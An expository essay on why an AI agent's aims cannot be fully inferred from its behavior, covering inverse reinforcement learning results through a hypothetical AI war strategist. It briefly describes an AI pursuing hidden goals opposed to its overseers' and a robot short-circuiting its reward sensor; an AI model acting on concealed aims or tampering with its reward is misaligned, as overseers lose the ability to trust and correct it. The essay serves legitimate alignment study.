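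An agent that always takes the best action shows us which action it prefers, but not by how much. Researchers often assume noisy optimality instead, which means that the agent chooses better actions more often but doesn't choose them every time. In the version that Cao and colleagues study, the agent also gets a bonus for varying its choices, with weight $\lambda$, and it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability

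$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the value of being in situation $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ there and then following the best policy. Suppose a strategist at the bridgehead advances nine times in ten and otherwise holds. With $\lambda = 1$, advancing must be worth $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ more than holding.

That still isn't enough to fix the rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that we can choose any value function $v$ we like, and there will be exactly one reward function that has those values and produces the observed policy:

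$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to situation $s'$. Take victory to be worth 0. If we decide that the bridgehead is worth 0 as well, the formula gives −0.1 for advancing from it and −2.3 for holding. If we decide that the bridgehead is worth 5, the rewards are 4.9 and −1.8. Both strategists advance nine times in ten.

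Assigning every situation a value of 0 describes an agent that considers only the current step. This description fits any noisy policy, even one that looks like patient long-term planning. Cao and colleagues remark that many methods for inferring rewards tacitly assume that the agent is shortsighted in this way. In their view, the difficulty is separating what an agent gets from a step now from what it expects the step to bring later.

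Counting gives the same result. With ten situations and three options in each, a reward function consists of 30 numbers. The policy provides only two independent probabilities for each situation, or 20 in all, because the three probabilities must sum to one. That leaves ten numbers undetermined, one for each situation.

The function $v$ in the formula is a potential with its sign reversed, so all the reward functions that fit differ from one another by shaping. These differences don't affect the predicted behavior in the environment where we observed the agent. But the formula assigns each reward to a situation and an action, and computes it using that environment's dynamics. If the dynamics change, the credits no longer cancel, and the reward functions can predict different behavior. Cao and colleagues show that observing the agent under a second discount factor, or in a sufficiently different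 environment, removes the ambiguity except for a constant.

### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues worked out, for many kinds of data, which changes to a reward function an observer can't detect even with unlimited data. One such change, which we can call redistribution, moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. The victory-seeking strategist in the small war gets 1 for each attack. Suppose an offer-collecting strategist gets 10 when an attack brings a ceasefire offer and 0 when it doesn't. An attack brings an offer one time in ten, so this strategist also averages 1 per attack. Like the first strategist, it attacks forever and never accepts a ceasefire, although it wants only offers.

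| What the observer knows | Changes the observer can't detect |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every situation | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| How often a noisy agent takes each action in every situation | Shaping and redistribution |
| What an optimal agent does in the situations it visits | Any change that keeps the same actions best there, including nearly any change elsewhere |
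| The total reward of every course of events possible from the start | Shaping with a potential of 0 at the start, and any change to unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons between such courses of events | Shaping with the same potential at every start, and any change to unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons between fragments of possible courses of events | Only changes to impossible steps |

The top row allows more reward functions than shaping does. With the shaped rewards, the strategist at the bridgehead would advance whether holding gave −0.5 or −1,000, because holding is the worse choice at any reward below −0.4. A noisy strategist would hold much less often at −1,000 than at −0.5, so an observer could tell the two rewards apart.

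The last three rows require someone to score or compare whole courses of events, and a list of campaigns contains no such judgments. Noise helps here too. If a judge makes more mistakes when two courses are close in value, the rate of mistakes shows how close they are. A judge who never erred would give us only a ranking, as choices among sure outcomes do.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that most kinds of data are sufficient for computing an optimal policy in the same environment, with error-free comparisons as the notable exception. They assume that the agent chooses in the way the observer supposes, but acknowledge that human demonstrations rarely fit the standard models perfectly.

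Reward functions that produce the same best decisions in one environment can produce different ones in another. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an action's dynamics change, redistributing its reward across outcomes can leave its average reward the same under the old dynamics but give it any average under the new ones. For example, a strategist might get 2.5 when an attack brings no offer and −12.5 when it brings one. If one attack in ten brings an offer, the strategist averages 1 per attack, and nobody could tell it from the victory-seeking strategist. If the enemy weakens and starts making offers after half of all attacks, the average drops to −5, so this strategist stops attacking while the victory-seeking one continues.

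The theorem is less alarming when the change is small, because a large effect then requires extreme rewards, which the theorem allows. If the chance of an offer rises only from 0.1 to 0.11, the same drop to −5 requires rewards of 61 and −539. If we assume that all rewards lie between −10 and 10, that change can move the average by at most 0.2. The theorem also depends on allowing reward to vary with the result of a step. In the small war as first described, an attack gives the same reward whatever follows, so reward cannot be redistributed among its results.

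### Situations the strategist never visited

From a real record, an observer learns only what the agent did in the situations it visited. Skalse and colleagues find that, if the agent is optimal, the rewards in other situations could have almost any values, as long as they aren't so high or so low that the agent should have acted differently in the situations it visited.

This exception matters little in the small war. Suppose a strategist gets 1 for each attack and 0 for waiting, and let $D$ be the value to it of receiving a ceasefire offer. It would rather wait than risk an offer only if $D$ were below about −11.1. Twelve attacks therefore rule out strategists of this kind with $D$ below that value. The attacks put no upper limit on $D$, and they don't show whether the value would come from accepting the offer or from fighting on.

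In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove a sharper result for noisy agents and extend it from finite lists of situations to continuous ones, such as positions on a map. If the starting conditions and dynamics stay fixed, two reward functions produce the same behavior exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and by changes to the reward in situations the agent has no chance of visiting. For the behavior to match in those unvisited situations too, the reward functions must differ only by potential shaping. In the river example, a reward of −5 for withdrawing meets this stricter condition, but a reward of 0 does not.

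More data helps us estimate the part of the reward function that behavior can reveal. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as ground gained and lives lost, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the squared error in the weights is inversely proportional to the number of observed runs, so observing four times as many campaigns would roughly halve the error. But no amount of data can reveal a change in the weights that doesn't affect behavior.

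A noisy agent eventually tries every available action, so it can reach any situation that its environment allows. In the small war, this includes a ceasefire offer. The chance that a hundred attacks bring no offer is about 1 in 38,000, so an observer who kept watching would almost certainly see how the strategist responds to one. But the strategist can't withdraw across the river until somebody brings boats, so until then the observer can't see whether it would.

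## Why skill and aims cannot be separated by behavior alone

Until now, the observer has known how the strategist turns its objective into choices, either by always taking the best action or by taking better actions more often than worse ones. If the observer doesn't know this, the twelve attacks in *campaign* could come from a strategist that wants to avoid attacking but is very bad at getting what it wants.

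Nobody would believe that of a real strategist, but the record doesn't contain the reason for disbelieving it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that behavior alone never supplies the reason, and argues that a preference for simple explanations doesn't either. The paper considers a machine that tries to learn what people want by watching them, when people make systematic mistakes. Much of the argument also applies to a state that watches a machine.

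### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann split an agent into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner is any rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the agent's rationality and all of its biases. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with an observed policy $\pi$ if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" assumes the observer fully knows the environment and the agent's policy $\pi$, including what the agent would do in situations it has never met. Its first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof chooses the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. The policy therefore rules out no reward function. When the planner is unknown, an objective can fit the record even if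 some of the recorded choices would not have been best under it. Assuming that the agent always chooses optimally would exclude such objectives.

The small war gives examples of such pairs. We remove the option to wait during an offer, so the strategist chooses between attacking and waiting in *campaign*, and between attacking and accepting in *offer*. We also assume the state knows the strategist's whole policy, which is to attack in *campaign* and accept in *offer*. The state could hardly have better evidence of the strategist's behavior. The following five pairs all produce this policy.

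| Pair | How the planner chooses | Attack in *campaign* | Wait in *campaign* | Attack in *offer* | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-serving | Best long-run plan | −1 | 0 | −1 | 100 |
| Indifferent | Follows the policy whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | Highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy | Lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Reversed | Worst long-run plan | 1 | 0 | 1 | −100 |

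The first reading is the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann call the next three degenerate pairs, and anyone can construct them from the policy without understanding it. The indifferent strategist follows fixed rules and has no preferences. The greedy strategist is rewarded only for doing what the policy prescribes, which is the indicator reward again. The anti-greedy strategist is rewarded for doing anything else, and it always fails to do so.

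The reversed pair $(-p, -R)$ negates both the planner and the reward function of the sensible pair $(p, R)$. The planner $-p$ treats any reward function as $p$ would treat its negative, so $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Applying $-p$ to $-R$ therefore gives $p(R)$, which is the observed policy. For example, a strategist that makes peace at the first opportunity could prefer war but always choose the plan it likes least.

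All five pairs give the same forecasts, so an observer who only wants to predict the strategist needn't choose among them. The choice matters once somebody acts on the inferred reward function. Suppose engineers improve the strategist's planning and leave its reward function unchanged. If the state-serving pair was right, nothing changes in this war. If the reversed pair was right, the improved strategist attacks forever and turns down every ceasefire. The same would happen if a state inferred the reversed reward function and built a successor to pursue it.

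### At least half of the worst loss

Armstrong and Mindermann rule out the possibility that a cautious state could find a policy that does tolerably well whatever the true reward function is. They use a theorem from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which considers agents whose reward signal may be wrong. For example, a house robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it a perfect score. If every kind of error is possible, the robot can't tell whether the shower is bad and its reward signal is corrupt, or the shower is wonderful and the reward for baking cakes is corrupt. Armstrong and Mindermann treat an irrational agent's behavior as a corrupted version of its best behavior, so the observer faces the same problem as the robot.

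The regret of a policy is the gap between the best value attainable under a reward function and the value the policy gets:

$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) = V^*_R - V^\pi_R$$

The theorem states that for every policy $\pi$,

$$\max_R \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \text{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

Whichever policy the state adopts, it can't rule out a reward function under which that policy is at least half as bad as the worst possible policy.

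The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. Under $R$, let the best attainable total be $M$ and the worst $m$, and let the chosen policy get $G$. Under $-R$ every total changes sign, so the best is $-m$ and the policy gets $-G$. The two regrets add up to

$$(M - G) + (G - m) = M - m$$

so at least one of them is half of $M - m$ or more. (Everitt and colleagues use rewards between 0 and 1, and pair $R$ with $1 - R$.)

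Once an offer arrives in the small war, accepting it is worth 100 under the state-serving reward function, and the worst plan, attacking forever, is worth −10. A state that accepts therefore has no regret if that reward function is right and a regret of 110 if the reversed one is. For a state that attacks forever, the two regrets are swapped. Choosing between these plans with a single fair coin toss is worth 45 on average under the state-serving reward function, and the regret is 55 whichever function is right. No policy can bring the larger of the two regrets below 55. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an even smaller example, in which an agent moves between two places without knowing which one carries all the reward. Without discounting, it can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable value.

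Since this is a result about the worst case, it contains no probabilities. A state that thought the reversed pair a thousand times less likely than the sensible one would expect to lose only about 0.11 by accepting the ceasefire, and should accept it. But it would have to get the figure of a thousand from somewhere. To say how likely the observed policy is under a reward function, we must add up over all the planners the agent might have:

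$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

We cannot compute the left side without $P(p)$, the probability of each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that we cannot derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise.

### Why more wars do not help

An observer can learn more about an agent known to be optimal by watching it in new environments, because each new choice rules out the reward functions under which it would have been a mistake. For example, when boats let the army withdraw from the bridgehead, we learned something from the strategist's response about the reward it puts on withdrawing. But if the strategist may make mistakes of any kind, its choices don't rule out any reward function, because any choice could be a mistake.

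Suppose the boats arrive and the strategist ignores them, advances and wins. A strategist that wants victory and plans well would do this (the sensible pair), and so would one that dreads victory and plans as badly as possible (the reversed pair). Because $-p(-R) = p(R)$ holds in every environment, no war can distinguish the two pairs. New environments can't rule out the other reward functions either, because they only add situations, and for any list of situations, some planner turns any given reward function into the behavior we see there.

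Asking the strategist what it wants raises the same difficulty. In an online discussion of the paper, one participant suggested that people reveal their planners when they say things like "if I was more rational, I would be exercising right now". Armstrong replied that a remark is an act like any other. We have to assume something about when and why people tell the truth before we can treat their remarks as evidence of their preferences. If the strategist says it serves the state, that statement is another output of its policy, and all five pairs can be extended to cover it.

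### Does the simplest explanation win?

Results of this kind are common and usually cause few problems. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of measurements, and scientists choose a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann make the more surprising claim that choosing the simplest explanation does not separate an agent's skill from its aims.

They measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. This length depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols. To rule this out, they list a few basic operations, such as running a planner on a reward function, turning a policy into its indicator reward, and negating both halves of a pair. They combine these into four recipes that turn any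 compatible pair into one of the degenerate pairs or into its own reversal. A language is *c-reasonable* if none of the recipes ever adds more than $c$ to a program's length. They argue that $c$ should be small in ordinary languages, where, for example, a greedy planner needs little more than a loop over the available actions.

To prove the result about degenerate pairs, let $K$ be the length of the shortest program for any compatible pair. Running that program gives the policy, and wrapping the policy in one of the recipes gives a degenerate pair of length at most $K + c$. If $K$ is 10,000 bits and $c$ is 100, every degenerate pair takes at most 10,100 bits, which is close to the minimum. The reversed pair is also at most $c$ longer than the original. Reversing it again restores the original, so it can't be more than $c$ shorter either.

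Adding a penalty for slow programs doesn't change much. The indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy. The greedy planner looks slower because it evaluates every action, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof in which it reads the reward function's code, detects an indicator reward and runs the policy directly. Another proposal is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes the three degenerate pairs but allows blends of them. In the small war, for example, a strategist could follow a rulebook in *campaign* and want exactly the prescribed action in *offer*.

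The argument so far shows that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any compatible pair can be, but not that they are simpler than the sensible pair. For that to be true, the sensible pair would have to be much more complex than the minimum. The paper presents this as a conjecture and supports it with mostly qualitative arguments.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" argues that a planner (how a person chooses actions) and a reward function (what the person wants) must together contain a great deal of information if they are to agree with human judgments about rationality. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A description of these people's planners has to state how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to settle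 questions on which people disagree. American and Indian subjects gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior, and some people, after hearing an argument, changed their minds about the rational answer to a well-known gambling puzzle. People have thought about human rationality for thousands of years, but nobody has found a simple procedure for extracting preferences from behavior.

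### The objection from physics

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, replied that the sensible pair might be the shortest way to generate the behavior. The proofs don't rule this out. A degenerate pair has to include some program that produces the policy. If the shortest such program runs a sensible planner on a sensible reward function, then each degenerate pair contains the sensible pair plus a little extra code. A search through programs from shortest to longest would then find the sensible pair first.

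He thought the three arguments for the conjecture missed this possibility. The sensible pair may be very complex, but human behavior is too, and only their relative complexity matters. The pair contains more information than the policy, but so does every other way of generating the policy. The long failure to find a simple procedure doesn't show that none exists, since physics is also unfinished.

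Kokotajlo also thought the argument would prove too much, because the same reasoning would make simplicity useless in physics, a conclusion few people draw. Physicists explain events by applying laws to initial conditions. One could instead propose empty initial conditions and a law that lists everything that happens, or initial conditions that list everything and a law that does nothing. Both alternatives are degenerate in the same way and nearly as short as the best theory.

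Armstrong answered that physicists want to predict events, which corresponds to finding the agent's policy, and that dividing the policy into a planner and a reward function is a separate step. Even with infinite data and unlimited reasoning, which would be enough for physicists, we would still have to decide what the agent wants. Kokotajlo countered that physicists also need to separate laws from conditions, because they want to know what would have happened if the conditions had been different. For example, a theory whose only law is a list of events would imply that publishing the nuclear launch codes would have changed nothing.

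Armstrong's second argument was that a sensible pair generates both the policy and a measure of how far each choice falls short of the agent's own aims. This measure is trivial for the degenerate pairs, but for a real person it's a long, irregular list. Unless that list follows from the policy in some simple way, a program that produces both must be longer than one that produces only the policy. Kokotajlo replied that Armstrong was assuming his conclusion, since on Kokotajlo's hypothesis the shortest program for the policy already contains the list. Armstrong accepted that this was possible, but thought someone should give a reason to believe it.

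Rohin Shah was willing to accept the conclusion about physics. He doubted that a theory chosen only for its simplicity and its fit to past events would answer questions about what might have been. If it did, he thought it would be because the world runs on simple laws that stay the same when the starting conditions change. He would be "astonished" if a reward function in people's heads drove their behavior in the same way. He added that if many pairs are about as complex as the right one, the right one is unlikely to be the very simplest. Kokotajlo answered that the rivals are mostly the right theory with an unnecessary complication added, so a search for the simplest wouldn't select them.

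### What is left of the simplicity result

Kokotajlo seems right that the paper doesn't show that simplicity favors a degenerate pair. Armstrong agreed that this half of the case has much weaker formal support than the other half. But Kokotajlo didn't believe his own hypothesis. He suspected that simplicity isn't enough, though for different reasons from the paper's. So the question is open, and nobody has established that a state could rely on simplicity to find its strategist's objective.

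The reversed pair is a harder problem for Kokotajlo, though less decisive than it looks. Under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit halves a program's probability, so a pair only ten bits longer starts out about a thousand times less likely. Two pairs of "comparable complexity" can therefore have very unequal odds. But which pair gets the better odds depends on the language. Engineers often write down costs to minimize instead of rewards to maximize, and in a language designed for that, the shorter program may be the one that minimizes $-R$. That program does the same computation with the signs changed. The two descriptions disagree only about whether the strategist wants the high numbers or the low ones, which is what the state was trying to find out.

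People judge each other's skill and aims from behavior every day, and they mostly agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what others probably want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. Armstrong has compared this to explaining lightning by the anger of Thor. That explanation feels simpler than electromagnetism because we already have the ability to understand anger, but it would be far more complicated for a machine without that ability. Our ability to judge motives evolved for understanding people, so we have less reason to trust it when we infer an AI agent's aims from its behavior.

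### What it takes to call a record excellent

One could object that this argument applies to people, who plan badly, and not to a strategist that has won twelve campaigns and evidently plans very well. Assuming that the strategist plans nearly perfectly does rule out the anti-greedy and reversed pairs, which require a planner that makes the worst choice by its own standards, such as one that loves war and always makes peace. It doesn't rule out the zero reward or the indicator reward, since the observed policy is optimal under both. This leaves the ordinary ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning, with its infinitely many candidate objectives.

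We cannot easily know whether an agent's planning is nearly perfect. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an agent's bias by its regret, which is always relative to a reward function, and every policy has zero regret under its own indicator reward. A state that calls a record excellent has scored it against an objective, normally the state's own.

This matters most when the policy contains something the state dislikes. Suppose the state learns that its strategist would attack in both *campaign* and *offer*. By the state's reward function, fighting on forever is worth −10 and accepting is worth 100, so an official may decide that the strategist shares the state's aims but has a blind spot about ceasefires, perhaps because it is too suspicious of the enemy. By the victory-seeking reward function, fighting on is worth 10 and accepting is worth 0, so the strategist is making the right choice. If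 the official is right, better intelligence about the enemy's intentions might solve the problem. If the strategist wants victories, better intelligence will help it win more of them, and the state should keep it away from the peace talks.

Losses can also be explained by either skill or aims. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, GPT-5.2 lost all of its open-ended games. It may have wanted above all to win but planned badly, or it may have planned well but cared about something more than winning.

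The reasoning isn't completely circular, because some evidence of skill doesn't depend on the state's objective. A strategist might forecast enemy movements accurately, or win many different games whose goals other people had set. This would show that it can plan for a wide range of goals, and assuming that it uses this ability for its own aims and not against them would be a modest further step. That assumption is still normative, since the reversed pair can also be made to fit the forecasts and the games. But it's a weak assumption that few people would reject, and it's enough to dismiss the reversed pair.

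Skill at forecasting battles doesn't show whether the strategist refused because of a blind spot or a love of victory. A strategist can be brilliant at forecasting battles and poor at judging diplomats, as many generals have been. To rule out the blind spot, the state would have to assume that the strategist plans well in *offer* in particular. If it tests this by checking whether the strategist makes the right choice there, it needs an objective to judge which choice is right. If it assumes good planning there without a test, it can treat the refusal as a sign of what the strategist wants, but that conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption.

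### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

In practice, researchers choose something between assuming perfect planning and assuming nothing. They write down a behavioral model, which states how the agent gets from its reward function to its policy, usually with some noise. Nobody expects the model to be exactly right, but Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that even a small error in the model can often lead to a large error in the inferred reward function.

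One measure of the distance between two reward functions compares how they rank all possible policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same and 1 if they are opposite. Almost all pairs of reward functions are near 0.5, which means that the two are almost unrelated. An observer whose inferred reward function is 0.5 away from the true one has therefore done about as well as someone who picked a reward function at random.

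The assumption that the agent always takes a best action is the most fragile. In their longer paper on partial identifiability, Skalse and Abate prove that it is not robust to any form of misspecification. This is partly because many reward functions that rank policies differently share the same best policies, so the observer can be wrong about the ranking even when the model is right.

The noisy model does better in one respect, because the inferred ranking of policies is still right if the observer is mistaken about how noisy the agent is. If a strategist at the bridgehead advances nine times in ten, then at one level of noise it must value advancing 2.2 points more than holding. If it chooses twice as carefully, the difference is 1.1 points. An observer who assumes the wrong level misjudges all the rewards by the same factor, which changes no decision. But any other kind of error in the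 model can make part of the ranking wrong.

Errors about the discount factor are much worse. Suppose a war offers two routes to victory and no other choices. The army can assault directly, or it can cross to the bridgehead and win from there. The strategist's discount factor is 0.89, but the observer thinks it's 0.90. The strategist crosses, and by its own reward function crossing is worth 5 more than the assault. The observer looks for a reward function that explains this. One that fits just as well as the true one under the observer's assumption charges an extra 900 for taking the bridgehead and pays an extra 1,000 for the step from there to victory, since 0.9 × 1,000 cancels the 900. At the strategist's real discount factor, the two don't cancel:

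$$-900 + 0.89 \times 1{,}000 = -10$$

Under the inferred reward function and the right discount factor, the assault scores 5 points higher than the crossing, so the strategist shouldn't have crossed if the observer's explanation were correct.

Skalse and Abate prove that for any behavioral model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, including all the standard ones, no error in the discount factor is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards. Large enough shaping terms can turn even a tiny mismatch in the discount factor into a large error in the inferred reward. They find this surprising, since researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to establish afterward which one produced a given policy.

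The same holds for errors about the dynamics, this time because of redistribution. In one of their examples, an agent that tries to go right on a slippery grid is equally likely to land straight to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. One reward function gives 1 for any landing to the right. Another gives −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for landing on either diagonal. Both give the opposite amounts for landings to the left. These reward functions can't be told apart on the slippery grid, but on firm ground, where the agent always lands where it aims, the second makes it go left. An observer who wrongly believes that the ground is firm, or only slightly less slippery than it is, can therefore infer a reward function that is badly wrong. In war, the outcomes of actions are always somewhat uncertain, and nobody knows their probabilities exactly.

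A third result concerns errors in the observed policy, which any estimate from a finite record will contain. A noisy strategist with a very faint preference for advancing might advance 50.1% of the time, and one with the opposite preference 49.9%. An observer could not tell them apart from any realistic record, although they rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof relies on nearly indifferent agents. Excluding small reward functions doesn't solve this, because a large reward function can also express only a faint preference between policies. Still, the problem hardly arises for a strategist that attacks twelve times out of twelve.

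These theorems concern guarantees, so they show that an observing state could be badly misled, not that it usually will be. But they don't depend on the strategist having a strange objective. Skalse and Abate argue that a mismatch in the discount factor or the dynamics remains a problem whatever the true reward function is, and that it makes little difference how the learning method chooses among equally good explanations. Limits on the size of rewards should help more. If the inferred reward function could add or subtract no more than 10 at any step, the mismatch in the example would shift the comparison by about 0.1 instead of 10. The observer would then have to be sure that the strategist's real rewards stay within the same limits.

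Some experimental evidence is also encouraging. Skalse and Abate cite work by Chan and colleagues, who tried many models of human irrationality and found that wrong models can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. Improving the model of a strategist means finding out how it actually plans, including what it believes about the dynamics. An observer who uses the true chance that an attack brings an offer has the wrong model if the strategist believed the chance was different.

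## How beliefs and aims jointly explain a decision

A strategist may recommend a strike because it doesn't mind failing or because it doesn't expect to fail. Take two strategists that face the same decision. For both, a successful strike is worth 1 and holding back is worth 0. The balanced strategist gives a loss the same weight as a gain, and thinks the strike is 60% likely to succeed. The cautious strategist gives a loss eight times as much weight, and thinks success is 90% likely. The strike is then worth

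$$\text{balanced: } 0.6 - 0.4 \times 1 = 0.2 \qquad \text{cautious: } 0.9 - 0.1 \times 8 = 0.1$$

so both strike. Now suppose that new intelligence convinces both of them that the chance is 70%. The strike is worth 0.4 to the balanced strategist, which goes ahead. To the cautious strategist it is worth 0.7 − 2.4 = −1.7, so it holds.

### What one strike reveals

Let $p$ be the chance of success that a strategist believes in, and $k$ the weight it gives to a loss. It strikes if $p$ is greater than $k(1-p)$, which is to say if

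$$k < \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The right-hand side is the odds of success. An observer who sees the strike learns only that this inequality holds, which places no limit on $k$ or $p$ alone. If the strategist put the chance of success at 60%, its $k$ is below 1.5. If it put the chance at 90%, its $k$ is below 9. An official who assumes that the cautious strategist shared the intelligence service's 60% estimate will conclude that it weighs losses less than 1.5 times as heavily as gains, when the true figure is 8.

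Varying the stakes may not distinguish the two strategists. Suppose the cautious strategist, who weighs losses eight times as heavily as gains, puts the odds of success at 12 to 1, a chance of about 92%, while the balanced strategist puts them at 3 to 2. If a strike would gain $g$ or lose $l$, the balanced strategist goes ahead when $1.5g > l$ and the cautious one when $12g > 8l$, which is the same condition. At those odds they agree about every strike, whatever the stakes, and they would still agree after a report that doubled the odds for both. To tell them apart, we have to bring them to the same belief or find out what each believes.

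The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example that someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises this problem for AI assistants that learn what people want by watching them. A common simplification is to have the assistant learn the facts for itself and infer only the person's tastes from their choices. But if the assistant and the person have different beliefs about the facts, they may decide differently even when their tastes match.

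*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets us predict the third. We can usually make a reasonable guess at what an animal is after, such as feeding, fleeing, fighting or mating, so we can infer something about its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, we are often unsure about both the beliefs and the desires.

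An official could tell the strategist that the chance is 70%, but that settles its beliefs only if it believes the figure. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to talk Gemini out of the claim, which they took as a sign that the prompt had changed its belief. Other prompts cast Gemini in implausible stories, such as one about a secret agent guarding classified papers under the White House. In those cases, Gemini almost always dropped the part when told to stop roleplaying. A strategist in an exercise might treat "70%" as a fact or as part of a story, and we would have to interpret its choice differently in each case.

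### Knowing the aim but not the beliefs

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an agent that always chooses what it expects to be best. The observer can measure the agent's utility, so they don't have to guess its aim. But they still can't determine from its behavior what it will do in a new situation, because they don't know its world model (its representation of what its actions would cause).

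Bellot and colleagues represent a world model as a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each variable from its causes and from chance. The equations also cover interventions, which set a variable directly and override its usual causes. An agent is grounded in an environment if it has correct beliefs about how likely each possible outcome of each decision is there. Two agents grounded in the same environment can still disagree about the effects of interventions that neither has encountered.

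In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, and wants as many patients as possible to get well. Doctors now plan to give every patient a second drug that holds blood pressure at a certain level. Patients come in five equally common types, which the observer can't tell apart. The AI might have either of two world models.

| Patient type | Already at the drug's level? | What works without the drug | With the drug, model 1 | With the drug, model 2 |
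|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | No | B only | Neither | A only |
| 3 | No | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | Yes | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | No | Neither | B only | A only |

Without the drug, the two models agree on everything, so the AI is grounded with either one and the observer sees the same data. With the drug, model 1 implies that B works for 80% of patients and A for 20%, and the AI chooses B. Model 2 implies that A works for 80% and B for 40%, and the AI chooses A.

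The data do limit how strongly the AI can prefer one treatment to the other. The drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients who are already at its level. Treatment B works for all of them and A for half. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond at that level. In the case least favorable to B, A works for all of that 60% and B for none, so B succeeds with 40% of all patients and A with 80%, and B trails by 0.4. In the case least favorable to A, A succeeds with 20% of all patients and B with everyone, so A trails by 0.8. Before seeing any data, the observer would have had to allow for either treatment trailing by as much as 1. Even with the narrower range, the AI could still choose either treatment.

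### What an observer can still rule out

An agent is *weakly predictable* in a changed situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, whichever of the possible world models the agent has. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out every decision but one. Theorem 1 in the paper by Bellot and colleagues gives the exact condition for an intervention that fixes a variable at some value $z$. In the simplest case, outcomes are either good or bad and the agent has no other information about the case. The observer can then rule out a decision $d^*$ if some alternative $d$ satisfies

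$$P_d(\text{good}, z) > P_{d^*}(\text{good}, z) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)$$

The left side is the share of past cases under $d$ in which $z$ held without the intervention and the outcome was good. This is the worst $d$ could do after the intervention. The right side is the best $d^*$ could do, because it counts every case without $z$ as a success. If no two decisions meet the condition, then for any pair we can construct two world models that fit the data but rank the pair in opposite orders.

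For example, suppose a strategist has often had to choose between a landing and a blockade, and a neighboring country stayed neutral in 90% of those wars. A treaty now guarantees its neutrality. In 80% of the wars with a landing, the neighbor was neutral and the landing succeeded. For blockades, the figure is 30%. Under the treaty, a landing would therefore succeed at least 80% of the time. A blockade would succeed at most 40% of the time, even if it would have worked in all of the 10% of wars in which the neighbor wasn't neutral. A grounded strategist that wants success will therefore not choose the blockade, whatever else it believes.

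This only works for conditions that occur often in the record. Unless the agent's own decisions affect $z$, $z$ must have held in more than half of the past cases before the observer can rule anything out. If $z$ is a ceasefire offer and the record contains none, both gaps can be as low as −1. An observer who knows the strategist's utility exactly, but nothing more about its world model, can't predict whether the strategist would accept an offer.

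Bellot and colleagues also analyze versions of the medical example in which the observer knows less or the change is harder to describe.

| What the observer knows | Lowest gap, B over A | Lowest gap, A over B |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded and wants patients to get well | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues a proxy that counts at least 90% of recoveries as good | −0.64 | −0.82 |
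| It pursues a proxy with no known relation to recovery | −1 | −1 |
| In a new population, 90% are at the drug's level, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure has changed, but not what | −1 | −1 |

In the rows about proxies, the observer is unsure of the aim as well as the beliefs, as with the two strikes. The bounds stay informative as long as the proxy has some connection to the measured outcome. Without one, the observer can't use the agent's behavior to predict what it will do next. The last row holds for any data. If the strategist knows only that "the politics have changed" and the observer knows no more, the observer can't rule anything out.

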